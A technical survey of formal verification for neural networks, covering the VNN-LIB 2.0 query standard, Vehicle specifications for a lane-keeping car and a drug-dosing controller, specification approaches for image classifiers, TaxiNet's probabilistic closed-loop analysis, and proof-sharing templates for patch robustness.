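VNN-LIB 1.0 provided no way to state whether a query used exact real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. It also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove that a verifier or a query-writing tool was correct.

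### Network theories

A new grammar alone could not fix this, because a VNN-LIB query depends on a separate ONNX file, whereas an SMT-LIB formula contains everything a solver needs. Roy and colleagues kept the separate file because it lets people verify the exact file they will deploy. But ONNX has no formal semantics either, and its developers keep changing it. A working group began formally defining a subset of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026.

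Roy and colleagues' answer is the "network theory", a list of everything VNN-LIB needs to know about a model format:

- the types of number it supports, and which values each type contains
- how to refer to a model, and to the result of any operation inside it
- which shapes of input and output a model has
- which mathematical function a model computes
- how arithmetic and comparison work for each type of number

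The rules of VNN-LIB 2.0 refer only to the items on this list. Filling in the list for a version of ONNX therefore completes the definition of the query language for that version. If ONNX later gains a new type of number, only the list has to change. The verifier reads the ONNX version from the network file and should report an error if a query involves files with different versions.

This isolates the problem with ONNX but doesn't solve it. A query now has an exact meaning whenever the network does, but someone still has to define exactly what an ONNX network means. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, which checks every step of a proof that a person writes. That protects the standard against internal contradictions, but not against a wrong account of what an ONNX operation does.

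The word "real" in the query above lets the verifier assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, so the proof may not hold for the network that runs. An author who writes "float32" instead asks about 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, including rounding. Roy and colleagues included the "real" option because many existing verifiers assume exact arithmetic. The option doesn't make those verifiers' proofs any stronger, but anyone who reads the file can see the weakness.

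### Queries about more than one network

Some requirements compare two runs of the same network. One example from earlier is that a predicted house price should not fall when the floor area grows. In version 2.0, the core of the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A real [1,2])
  (declare-output P real [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  B real [1,2])
  (declare-output Q real [1,1]))

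(assert (> B[0,0] A[0,0]))
(assert (== B[0,1] A[0,1]))
(assert (< Q[0,0] P[0,0]))
```

A and B are houses, each described by its floor area and age. The verifier searches for a pair in which B is larger than A, the same age, and cheaper. The "equal-to" line specifies that both names refer to the same file, so the verifier can use bounds from one copy for the other.

The keyword "isomorphic-to" declares that two networks have the same structure but different weights. This lets users check how much the output of a retrained or rounded network differs from the original's. For example, if the output of the two-input example changes from h1 − h2 to h1 − 1.1·h2, the original and changed outputs never differ by more than 0.1, because h2 never exceeds 1. A query can also constrain values in hidden layers, or involve networks with several inputs, such as an image and its metadata.

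Verifiers don't have to support all of this, and each tool reports what it accepts through a common command-line interface included in the standard. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced free libraries for reading queries, meant to make the switch easier. They ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than the code in some existing verifiers. Roy and colleagues wrote that several leading teams had committed to the new version.

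A VNN-LIB query covers only a fixed number of passes through the networks it names, so it cannot express a property such as "the aircraft never collide."

### From the road to the network

Vehicle begins with the system-level specification. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the proof into two statements:

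1. The network meets a specification ψ.
2. Any controller that meets ψ, whatever it is, keeps the system safe.

A verifier checks the first statement. The second concerns only physics and ordinary software, not the weights, so theorem provers handle it well.

Vehicle's main example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The example comes from a 1990 paper by Boyer, Green and Moore, who used a hand-written controller. At each step a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, and the controller uses the current and previous readings to change the car's sideways velocity. The system-level specification is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

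Write p for position, v for sideways velocity, w for wind speed, s for the sensor reading and c for the controller. The model of the car is

w_(k+1) = w_k + d_(k+1), where d is the change in the wind

p_(k+1) = p_k + v_k + w_(k+1)

s_(k+1) = p_(k+1) + e_(k+1), where e is the sensor error

v_(k+1) = v_k + c(s_(k+1), s_k).

The second equation gives v_k + w_(k+1) = p_(k+1) − p_k. With that, velocity and wind speed drop out of the formula for the following position:

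p_(k+2) = 2·p_(k+1) − p_k + c(s_(k+1), s_k) + d_(k+2).

The controller sees readings, not positions, so the next step is to replace each p on the right by s − e:

p_(k+2) = [c(s_(k+1), s_k) + 2·s_(k+1) − s_k] − 2·e_(k+1) + e_k + d_(k+2).

The sensor errors contribute at most 0.75 and the wind at most 1. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, which leaves 1.25 for the expression in square brackets. A car on the road never produces a reading beyond 3.25, so the network specification is:

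If |s_(k+1)| ≤ 3.25 and |s_k| ≤ 3.25, then |c(s_(k+1), s_k) + 2·s_(k+1) − s_k| < 1.25.

If the last two positions were on the road, the next one is too, and the same argument applies to each later step, so the proof covers any number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues note that the closed-loop tools in the ARCH competition, which cover only a fixed period, could not prove this theorem.

A person has to find the number 1.25, or its equivalent in another system. For the car, this takes a few lines of algebra. For the existing ACAS Xu networks, no such specification can succeed over the full range of speeds, because those networks would violate any specification that ruled out Bak and Tran's near-collisions.

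### Metres and normalised numbers

Networks train best on inputs of similar size, so developers usually rescale them. Before passing a reading of x metres to the network, the car's software converts it into (x + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1. The network specification is written in metres, but the verifier needs a query about the rescaled numbers. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) call the lack of a practical way to connect the two the "embedding gap".

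Without a tool like Vehicle, someone has to do the conversion by hand. If a and b are the rescaled current and previous readings and y is the network's output, both a and b range from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and a counterexample has to satisfy one of these two conditions:

y + 16·a − 8·b ≥ 5.25

y + 16·a − 8·b ≤ 2.75

An expert on cars could not easily tell whether these numbers are right, and a mistake can make a correct proof useless. For example, suppose a network outputs exactly its second input minus twice its first. If its inputs are in metres, the expression in the specification is always 0, so the network passes easily. But if the car's software rescales the readings before passing them to the network, both inputs are 0.5 in the centre of the road, and the network outputs −0.5 when it should output 0. Even with no wind and a perfect sensor, the car then drifts to −0.5, −1.4 and −2.5 metres,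 and on the fifth step it leaves the road at −3.6.

Even published specifications can be inconsistent about input scaling. In the main text of the 2026 paper, the listing for the car applies the controller directly to readings in metres. In the Vehicle-generated files in the appendix, the controller receives rescaled readings. The listing is probably abbreviated for print, but the two versions state different requirements.

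In Vehicle, the user writes the rescaling into the specification and states everything else in metres. Condensed into one statement, the requirement on the car's controller is:

```
safe = forall now . forall before .
  (-3.25 <= now <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= before <= 3.25) =>
  -1.25 < controller (normalise [now, before]) ! 0
          + 2 * now - before < 1.25
```

The "! 0" selects the network's only output. Vehicle's compiler eliminates the variables in metres and produces the two queries itself. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

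### One specification, three uses

The first use of a specification is in training, because networks often fail to learn it from data alone. Vehicle can translate the specification into a loss function, whose value training is meant to reduce. For the car, this function could sample pairs of readings and measure how far the expression lies outside the permitted range. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the network meets the specification on every input.

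To get that guarantee, Vehicle passes its queries to Marabou. It then exports the specification to a theorem prover as a lemma, a proved statement that other proofs can use. The prover treats the network as an unknown function with this one known property. Vehicle supports four provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra), and Daggitt and colleagues proved the theorem about the car in each.

They kept the network itself out of the provers for a practical reason. The largest networks that anyone had verified entirely inside such a prover had a few hundred neurons. The price is that the final theorem depends on several programs that the prover doesn't check:

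| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Any controller that meets the specification keeps the modelled car on the road | People wrote the proof and the theorem prover checked it |
| The queries in rescaled numbers match the specification in metres | Vehicle's compiler; its developers proved the method correct in Agda, but users have to trust the code |
| No input satisfies either query | Marabou, which users have to trust |
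| The lemma in the theorem prover matches the specification in Vehicle | Vehicle's exporter, which users have to trust; its developers give a proof of the method on paper |
| The network file is the one that Marabou checked | In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle compares a digital fingerprint of the file; in Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, the user has to make sure |
| The real car, wind and sensor behave like the model | Nothing; this is an assumption |

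If developers retrain the network, its fingerprint no longer matches, and the old Agda proof fails until someone verifies the new file. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra don't check Vehicle's records in this way, so an outdated lemma could remain in use there. Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace trust in Marabou with proofs that the theorem prover itself can check.

### What the car theorem assumes

The theorem limits how quickly the wind changes but not how strong it gets. After 50 steps the wind in the model can push the car sideways by 50 metres per step, and the car stays on the road by steering against it at about the same speed, which no real car could do. The model also treats the car as a point, so when its position is 2.9 metres from the centre it counts as on the road, although nearly half of a real car would be over the edge.

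The theorem also assumes that the sensor error stays within 0.25 metres. A sensor that freezes or stops detecting the road can be wrong by far more, and the theorem then doesn't apply. Two further assumptions are that the car's software rescales readings exactly as the specification does and that the network computes with exact numbers.

Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario. The formula "previous reading minus twice the current reading" meets the specification, so this car does not need a neural network. A real controller would also have to avoid obstacles and reach a destination.

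### A drug that enters the blood continuously

The 2026 paper also covers a harder case, a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. A network chooses each dose based on the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The system-level specification is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, including between doses.

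In the model, a dose D raises the concentration after time t by

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V·(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)),

where k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration from each dose rises to a peak and then falls. If every earlier dose is past its peak when the next one arrives, the earlier contributions can only shrink from then on. So it is enough to require that

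current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

The time of the peak involves a logarithm, which Marabou can't handle. Daggitt and colleagues therefore used fractions slightly above and below the exact values in the query, and proved in Rocq that these fractions are bounds. They used Vehicle to train a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and Marabou verified it. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. According to Daggitt and colleagues, it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

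The theorem relies on a model that treats the body as a single container of blood, and on correct values of k_a, k_e and V for the patient. It also requires doses to be far enough apart. With the values in the exported file, a dose peaks after about 0.25 units of time and the next dose follows after 2.

Marabou's limited support for strict inequalities forced another compromise. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the exported specification only requires the dose to be below 0.001. A dose of that size could push the concentration about 0.00004 above the limit of 30. That excess is medically trivial, but it would violate the theorem as stated.

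The specification also rules out only overdoses. A network that gave the patient almost no antibiotic would satisfy it.

Vehicle can verify only the properties that its underlying verifier can handle. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, but other researchers have translated closed-loop benchmarks from the ARCH competition into network specifications that need nonlinear ones. Some verifiers handle nonlinear conditions, but Daggitt and colleagues cannot connect Vehicle to them until those verifiers support VNN-LIB 2.0.

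## Specifications for networks that read images

The car controller in the last section received distances in metres, so its specification could refer to those distances. A network that reads camera images receives pixels, and nobody has a formula over pixels that picks out pedestrians. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a stop sign, for which the formula would have to cover every possible position, shape and colour.

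Local robustness avoids the problem because it needs only a picture that a person has already labelled. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives this as one reason research has concentrated on local robustness. The patch and rotation specifications in the next section also start from given pictures.

Such proofs cover very few of the inputs a network will receive in use. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) shows a test image of a handwritten 1 whose nearest training image differs from it by up to 0.53 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the training image by at most 0.2 per pixel is enough to make the network read an 8, so any region around it that is large enough to include the test image also contains a counterexample. The largest ε in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and any two images of the same digit are much further apart, so proving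 robustness at that ε around every training image would cover none of the test images.

### What else one might specify

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, sorted the properties that researchers had considered into ten overlapping groups:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| System-level specification | A moving car keeps a minimum distance from every object |
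| Input-output robustness | A small change to a picture does not change its class |
| Input-output relation | Any precondition and postcondition, such as the ACAS Xu properties |
| Semantic invariance | Moving or resizing a car in the picture does not change the answer "car" |
| Monotonicity | All else being equal, a higher income never costs an applicant the loan |
| Fairness | The chance of a loan does not depend on a sensitive attribute |
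| Distributional assumption | Inputs in use resemble the training data statistically |
| Coverage criterion | A set of tests activates certain neurons |
| Temporal specification | A network with memory reacts to a signal within a set time |
| Specification of the learning algorithm | The training program computes what its designers intended |

For perception tasks that imitate human sight, Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write. The system around the network is easier to specify. Their example is an automatic emergency brake:

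At all times, if the car is moving, then distance(car, object) > Δ.

This formula is about cars and objects, not pixels. Daggitt and colleagues could use algebra to turn a requirement of this kind into a network specification because they had an equation for the sensor, but there is no such equation for a camera. Seshia and colleagues had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from system-level requirements, but those constraints only show where to look for counterexamples.

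As a bridge, they propose semantic robustness. Let s describe a scene (the cars, the pedestrians, the road) and let R(s) be the picture of that scene. The specification is then:

If scenes s and s′ are similar, then f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) are similar.

Someone still has to supply R. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues suggest building specifications from the simulators that developers already use. A proof based on such a specification covers simulated images, and its value for real images depends on how closely the simulator matches the camera.

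### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues replace the missing formula with another neural network, which they call a specification network. Suppose f steers the car and g reports whether a picture contains a stop sign. The specification is:

For every picture x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

For a verifier, this is a query about two networks that share an input. VNN-LIB 2.0 can now express such queries directly, but in 2022 the researchers had to modify Marabou to accept them.

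The car should brake for every real stop sign. The proof guarantees this only if g recognises every real stop sign, which nobody has proved. If g misses a sign, the picture falls outside the precondition, and the specification allows any output from f. If g reports a sign that isn't there, the specification requires f to brake, so a good f may fail.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits and ten types of German traffic sign. The main property was "if g recognises class c, then f outputs c". The classifiers used to test it were tiny, with three hidden layers of 10 or 12 neurons each, and the traffic sign images were only 16 pixels wide. On the digits, the verifier timed out once and found counterexamples in every other case. On the traffic signs, it proved the property for every network.

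Those proofs are probably vacuous. Xie and colleagues believe that g never recognised its class at such a low resolution, in which case no image satisfied the condition and f could not violate the property. The verifier does not distinguish such proofs from others. Two further properties failed in every test, so none of the 2,200 tasks yielded a proof that clearly establishes anything about a digit or a traffic sign. However, nobody had trained the networks to satisfy these properties.

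The counterexamples were more useful than the proofs. A verifier that can choose any pixels often returns random noise as a counterexample, so Xie and colleagues added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which tends to reproduce unfamiliar pictures badly. When they admitted only pictures that the autoencoder reproduced closely, the counterexamples resembled digits, which a developer can learn something from.

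The specification network also adds its own neurons to the query, which makes verification harder. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods like this one cannot handle large networks with high-dimensional inputs.

### The network's own activity as the precondition

Geng and colleagues look for the definition inside the network under test. Pictures of the same digit may differ greatly in their pixels and still activate many of the same neurons. An activation pattern lists some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. To find the pattern for the digit 1, the researchers run all training images of a 1 through the network and choose a threshold δ, for example 0.99:

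1. If a neuron is active for at least 99% of the images, the pattern requires it to be active.
2. If a neuron is active for at most 1% of them, the pattern requires it to be inactive.
3. The pattern ignores every other neuron.

The specification then requires that every input producing this pattern of neuron states be classified as a 1. It uses no ε or reference image. The pattern also makes verification easier, because the neurons whose states it fixes are no longer unstable.

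For a network with four layers of 256 neurons, Marabou proved this specification for the digit 1 over the entire input space. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 follow the pattern, or 84%, the highest share for any of the ten digits. Adding up the published counts for all ten patterns gives a coverage of 78% of the test images.

The results depend heavily on δ. With δ = 1, the pattern for the digit 1 fixes fewer neurons and covers 99% of the test images, but the verifier found counterexamples even among inputs within 0.2 of a training image. With δ = 0.90, the pattern covers only 11%.

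Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were mixed. Geng and colleagues took seven images with known counterexamples and combined the patterns with an ordinary limit on pixel changes. At ε = 0.12, ten times the smallest value they tested, they proved three of the seven with δ = 0.9. Each of these proofs rules out only one wrong class.

The weakness is that the definition comes from the network being verified. The theorem guarantees that the network outputs 1 whenever its neurons activate in the pattern that a 1 usually produces. The theorem still holds if a picture of a 7 produces that pattern and the network misreads it as a 1. The pattern also refers to particular neurons, so developers have to find a new pattern as well as a new proof after retraining.

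A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), searches for the pattern that fixes the fewest neurons and is still sufficient for a proof. It also estimates such patterns without a verifier, which allows larger models, but formally verifying the estimated patterns remained impractical.

### From an English sentence to a query

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, keep to specifications about one given input but let the user state them in English. For images, their pipeline has four steps:

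1. A language model, GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, extracts the objects and the action from the sentence. "Can the prediction change if both beak and legs are missing?" becomes the objects "beak" and "legs" and the action "remove". The model must choose one of nine actions, such as adding noise, rotating or increasing the brightness.
2. Grounding DINO, an existing model that finds objects from a description, draws boxes around them. The user can approve the region.
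3. A program combines the picture, the boxes and the action into a verifier query.
4. An ordinary verifier answers it.

For tables of data, the language model picks a column instead of an object. It turns the question "Could I get the loan if I had fewer dependents?" into the column for dependents and the action "decrease".

The researchers tested the pipeline on 1,000 loan applications and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The language models extracted the right request in 85% to 100% of cases. Finding the right part of the bird was much harder. The detector's best single configuration succeeded in 55% of cases, so nearly half of the bird queries would be about the wrong region if nobody checked the boxes. In 83% of cases, at least one configuration succeeded, which is roughly the rate a careful user could reach by looking through all the proposals and picking the right one. The framework's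 design also covers sound recordings, but the researchers have not implemented that part.

Some of the errors have clear causes. Under one version of its instructions, the language model gives only bare object names, so "front wheels" becomes "wheels". When set to accept weaker matches, the detector may mark the whole bird as well as its beak, so the program discards any box that encloses another. That rule also discards a correct box if the detector wrongly marks something inside it. Even a correct box includes some background, so Elboher and colleagues plan to use exact outlines instead.

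The sentence can also lose meaning before it reaches the detector. The language model's output has one field for the object or column and one for the action, but none for the amount of change or for whether the user asked if something could happen or if it always would. A verifier may correctly answer yes to one of those two questions and no to the other.

### TaxiNet: replacing the network with its error rates

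TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network reads a 360×200-pixel colour image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The system-level specifications are that the aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line or point more than 35 degrees away from it.

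The closed-loop methods used for ACAS Xu would need a formula for the camera image at every position. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and the network in the model with a table of probabilities. They divide distance into five classes and angle into three, and count how often TaxiNet mistakes one class for another on 11,108 labelled images. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet classifies 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. The model therefore uses 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021 as the probabilities of these three outputs when the aircraft points straight ahead.

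The loop becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves between finitely many states with known probabilities. In one path to failure, the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet reads it as pointing left, so the controller steers right, and the aircraft then points right. If TaxiNet reads "left" again, the controller may steer further right and turn the aircraft past the permitted angle. With the published probabilities, the aircraft has about a 1% chance of exceeding that angle within two steps.

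The guarantee gives the probability p that an aircraft starting from the centre line leaves the taxiway within N steps. PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities exactly, analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. The size of TaxiNet does not affect the analysis, because no verifier is applied to the network's internals.

The guarantee has to be probabilistic because the same position can produce many different pictures, and TaxiNet misjudges the angle in 30% of them. To prove that the system never fails, someone would have to bound TaxiNet's error on every possible picture, which again requires a specification over pixels. The probabilities are also estimates from a sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for p, but they reached only N = 4 within a two-hour limit.

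They also added a run-time guard, which rejects a picture if certain neurons show values associated with past mistakes. It rejected 18% of the pictures, and accuracy on the angle rose from 70% to 76%. When the guard rejects a picture, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it stops. The calculated risk of leaving the taxiway fell, and the calculated chance of stopping was tiny. But the calculations assume that the pictures are independent, when low sun that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next nine.

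The analysis assumes that the images the network receives in use come from the same distribution as the 11,108 images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how much this assumption matters in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They split the images by lighting and found that TaxiNet judged the angle correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably starts centred and straight, the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line within 40 steps was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 0.307, which is about ten times the probability in bright light and just over half the probability in the dark.

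### Where the trust goes

A common objection to all of these methods is that they still rely on testing. People wanted a proof because they did not trust tests of a network, but they now have to trust a second network, a translation or a sample of images, which they can only test.

Xie and colleagues accept that their method needs good specification networks. They recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could issue reference networks. Separating the detector from the driving makes it easier to test, but both networks can still miss the same unusual sign, and the proof won't reveal that error.

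Geng and colleagues reply that labelled data is not a perfect standard either. They show a test image labelled 7 that a verified pattern assigns to the digit 1, and it does look like a 1 to a human. They also checked whether any input can follow the patterns of two different digits. With δ = 0.99, they proved that none can, but with δ = 1 they could construct such an input for every pair of digits. Even when the patterns don't contradict each other, they could still be wrong.

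Elboher and colleagues write that their framework preserves soundness and completeness. That is true of the verifier's answer to the query it receives, but the theorem does not cover the user's sentence. If the query refers to the wrong wheels, the proof can be sound without establishing what the user asked about. Asking the user to approve the region addresses this problem better than the theorem does, at least for mistakes that a person can see in a picture.

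In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure how far statistical models like TaxiNet's can be trusted in a new environment. They give each probability in the model a range instead of a single value and calculate β, the highest chance of failure that those ranges allow. Then they collect data in the new environment and estimate the chance, 1 − γ, that its true probabilities lie within the ranges. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider ranges raise 1 − γ but lower 1 − β. In two simulated tasks, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. It needs data from the place where the system will operate, so someone has to collect pictures on a dark taxiway before relying on the proof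 there.

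## Shared certificates: one proof covering many queries on the same network

Even when someone can write a specification for images, proving it often takes a huge number of queries. In *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification*, Singh (2022) estimates that experts write roughly 10,000 to 100,000 specifications for a network before it goes into safety-critical use.

In a patch attack, for example, the attacker sticks something onto an object or places it in the camera's view. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) notes that this requires no access to the system itself. In the specification, the pixels under the patch may take any value and all others stay fixed. For the 2×2 patches from the first section, a 28×28 digit image counts as robust only if the verifier proves all 729 queries, one for each position.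 *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) pushed intervals through the network separately for each position.

Merging the 729 regions into one query does not work. Every pixel lies under some patch, so in the smallest box containing all the regions, every pixel can take any value, and the box includes pictures of other digits.

Fischer and colleagues found that the queries can often be merged at an intermediate layer of the network. They prove once that a large set of values at that layer always leads to the right class. Any query whose values at that layer stay inside this set needs no further proof. These certificates are shared only between queries about the same network. FANC, covered in a later section, adapts such certificates to a modified network.

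### Why a patch can fit inside a different region

A verifier given two queries about the same image can propagate both input regions to layer k and get an abstract state for each. If the second state lies inside the first, the proof of the first query also covers the second. The remaining layers compute the same function for both, so whatever the proof establishes for the larger state also holds for the smaller one.

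Subsumption is surprising here because neither input region contains the other. A patch can change four pixels from black to white but leaves the other 780 unchanged. The usual maximum-norm region allows all 784 pixels to change by at most a small ε.

Fischer and colleagues tested how often the patch state lies inside the state of the maximum-norm region. They used a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, trained to be robust, with ε set to 0.1 or 0.2. For each value, they picked 1,000 images on which a box verifier could prove the classifier robust, and placed two patches at random on each image. The patch state lay inside more often at later layers and with the larger ε.

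They conjecture two explanations. The first is that abstract states pick up more impossible values at every layer, which normally makes verification harder but also makes the larger state more likely to contain the smaller one. The second is that a trained network gradually discards details of individual pixels and keeps what matters for the class, so similar images produce increasingly similar values in later layers.

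A rough calculation for a single neuron shows how subsumption can happen as early as the first layer. If all its weights have about the same size w, a patch shifts its weighted sum by at most 4w. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 can shift it by up to about 78w, or about half that if most pixels are black and can only get brighter. The patch's interval is therefore much narrower, and it extends beyond the other interval only if the four patched pixels account for more than about a tenth of the neuron's total weight. But subsumption has to hold for every neuron in the layer, so one neuron with its weight concentrated on the patched pixels is enough to prevent it.

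In a convolutional network, each neuron in the early layers reads only a small window of the image. If the window is 3×3 pixels, a patch can cover four of the nine, a large share of the neuron's input. Fischer and colleagues expect proof sharing to be hard in such networks until a later layer pools information from across the image, and by then less computation is left to skip.

### Making and using a template

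The set of values that Fischer and colleagues prove in advance is called a template. It is an abstract state at an intermediate layer from which the verifier has already proved the postcondition. For one image, the method works as follows:

1. Let every pixel change by up to ε, and use binary search to find the largest ε for which the verifier can prove local robustness.
2. Take the zonotope at layer k from that proof and compute the smallest box around it.
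3. Try to prove the postcondition from the box. If this fails, shrink the box towards its centre, again by binary search, until the proof succeeds. The result is the template.
4. For each patch position, propagate the input region to layer k and check whether the result lies inside the template. If it does, the query is proved.
5. If it doesn't, continue through the remaining layers and finish the proof in the usual way.

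The third step is necessary because a box doesn't record how the neurons' values depend on each other. The two-input network from the first section computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2, with the postcondition y ≥ −0.5. A zonotope was enough to prove this for all inputs between 0 and 1, but with no margin. The smallest box around that zonotope has h1 in [0, 2] and h2 in [−0.5, 1]. These intervals allow y = 0 − 1 = −1, which violates the postcondition, so the box can't be used to prove it.

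Shrinking the box to five sevenths of its width makes the proof work again. The template then covers h1 in [0.286, 1.714] and h2 in [−0.286, 0.786], and the lowest possible y is 0.286 − 0.786 = −0.5.

If a new query restricts both inputs to [0.3, 0.6], then h1 lies in [0.6, 1.2] and h2 in [0, 0.3]. These ranges are inside the template, so the verifier proves the query without computing y. For another query, with both inputs in [0, 0.1], h1 lies in [0, 0.2], which is outside the template. The verifier therefore has to bound y. It finds y ≥ −0.1, which is enough to prove the query.

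After the shrinking, the template doesn't even cover the input region it came from. This does not affect soundness, which rests on three facts:

- Every input in the new query's region produces a value inside its abstract state at layer k.
- That state lies inside the template.
- Every point in the template leads to an output that satisfies the postcondition.

The template can come from any method, as long as a sound verifier has proved the third fact. A badly chosen template wastes time but can't produce a false proof. Fischer and colleagues also show that the method loses no proofs. If a query falls outside the template, the fifth step gives the answer the verifier would have given without templates.

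This freedom allows the first step to be approximate. The zonotope method sometimes proves a region but fails on a smaller one inside it, so binary search may miss the largest provable ε, but a fairly large ε is enough for making a template.

### Why the template is a box

Zonotopes are more precise than boxes, but checking whether one general zonotope contains another is very slow because it requires going through the faces or corners of the shape. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, there are far too many of these. If the template is a more general polyhedron, each check requires solving a linear program, which Fischer and colleagues consider too slow to do for every query.

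With boxes, the check takes two comparisons per neuron, or 400 for a layer of 200 neurons. Converting a zonotope to a box also takes little computation, because each neuron's interval is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Fischer and colleagues therefore propagate zonotopes, which keeps the proofs precise, and switch to boxes only for the template and the comparison.

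### How much time a template can save

A template at an early layer lets the verifier skip more of the network, but fewer queries fit inside it. A later template contains more queries and saves less on each. Fischer and colleagues derived a formula for the resulting speed-up, and Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, write it in a cleaner form:

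S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

- S is the time without templates divided by the time with them.
- L is the number of layers and k is the layer with the templates.
- r is the number of queries about the image and m is the number of templates.
- ν is the time to propagate one query through one layer.
- λ is the cost of making one template, counted in ordinary proofs.
- η is the time to check one query against one template.
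- ρ is the subsumption rate, the share of queries that fall inside a template.

Without templates, r queries take time r·L·ν. With them, making the templates takes λ·m·L·ν, and each query then takes k·ν to reach layer k and η·m for the comparisons. A fraction 1 − ρ of the queries must also go through the remaining layers, which takes (L − k)·ν each. Dividing the first total by the second gives the formula. Templates save time only if ρ(L − k)/L is larger than the two overhead terms.

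In one experiment, the network had seven layers, the template was at the second layer, and 85.6% of the patches fell inside the template. With L = 7, k = 2 and ρ = 0.856, the last term is 0.856 × 5/7 = 0.611. Ignoring overheads, the speed-up S would be 1/(1 − 0.611), or about 2.6. The measured speed-up was 1.83.

Separate timings of the parts explain most of the difference. The formula assumes that every layer takes equally long, so the first two layers should take 29% of the time, but they took about 34%. Making the template and checking the queries added another 5% of the original running time. With these figures the estimate falls to about 2.0, still somewhat above the measurement.

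The same timings imply that making a template took about as long as 20 ordinary proofs. On this network, a template would therefore save time only after roughly 40 queries about the same image, a number that the 729 patch positions far exceed. For a single local robustness query, it would be slower than an ordinary proof.

### Results for patches

Fischer and colleagues tested the method on the first 100 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and of CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image is 32×32 pixels, so a 2×2 patch can be in 961 positions. For each dataset they used one network with seven layers of 200 neurons and one with nine layers of 500. They trained all four networks with interval bounds to resist patches. The benefit of templates depends strongly on this kind of training, as the next section describes.

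With one template, the seven-layer networks gave these results for different template layers:

| Template layer | MNIST: patches inside the template | MNIST: seconds per image | CIFAR-10: patches inside the template | CIFAR-10: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.10 | – | 3.27 |
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.94 | 0.1% | 2.98 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 1.15 | 27.1% | 2.53 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 1.22 | 33.7% | 2.32 |
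| 4 | 95.2% | 1.41 | 34.4% | 2.47 |

On MNIST, verification was fastest with templates at the second layer, although more patches fell inside the templates at later layers. The CIFAR-10 figures look less reliable. A template at the first layer contained almost no patches but still appears to have cut verification time by 9%, which subsumption can't explain, so small differences in that column probably don't mean much.

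For the remaining patch experiments, Fischer and colleagues placed templates at both the second and third layers. A query that doesn't match a template at the second layer can still match one at the third. The next table gives the results for all four networks.

| Network | Images proved robust | Individual patches proved | Patches inside a template | Seconds per image without templates | Seconds with templates |
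|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 × 200 | 81% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 2.10 | 1.10 |
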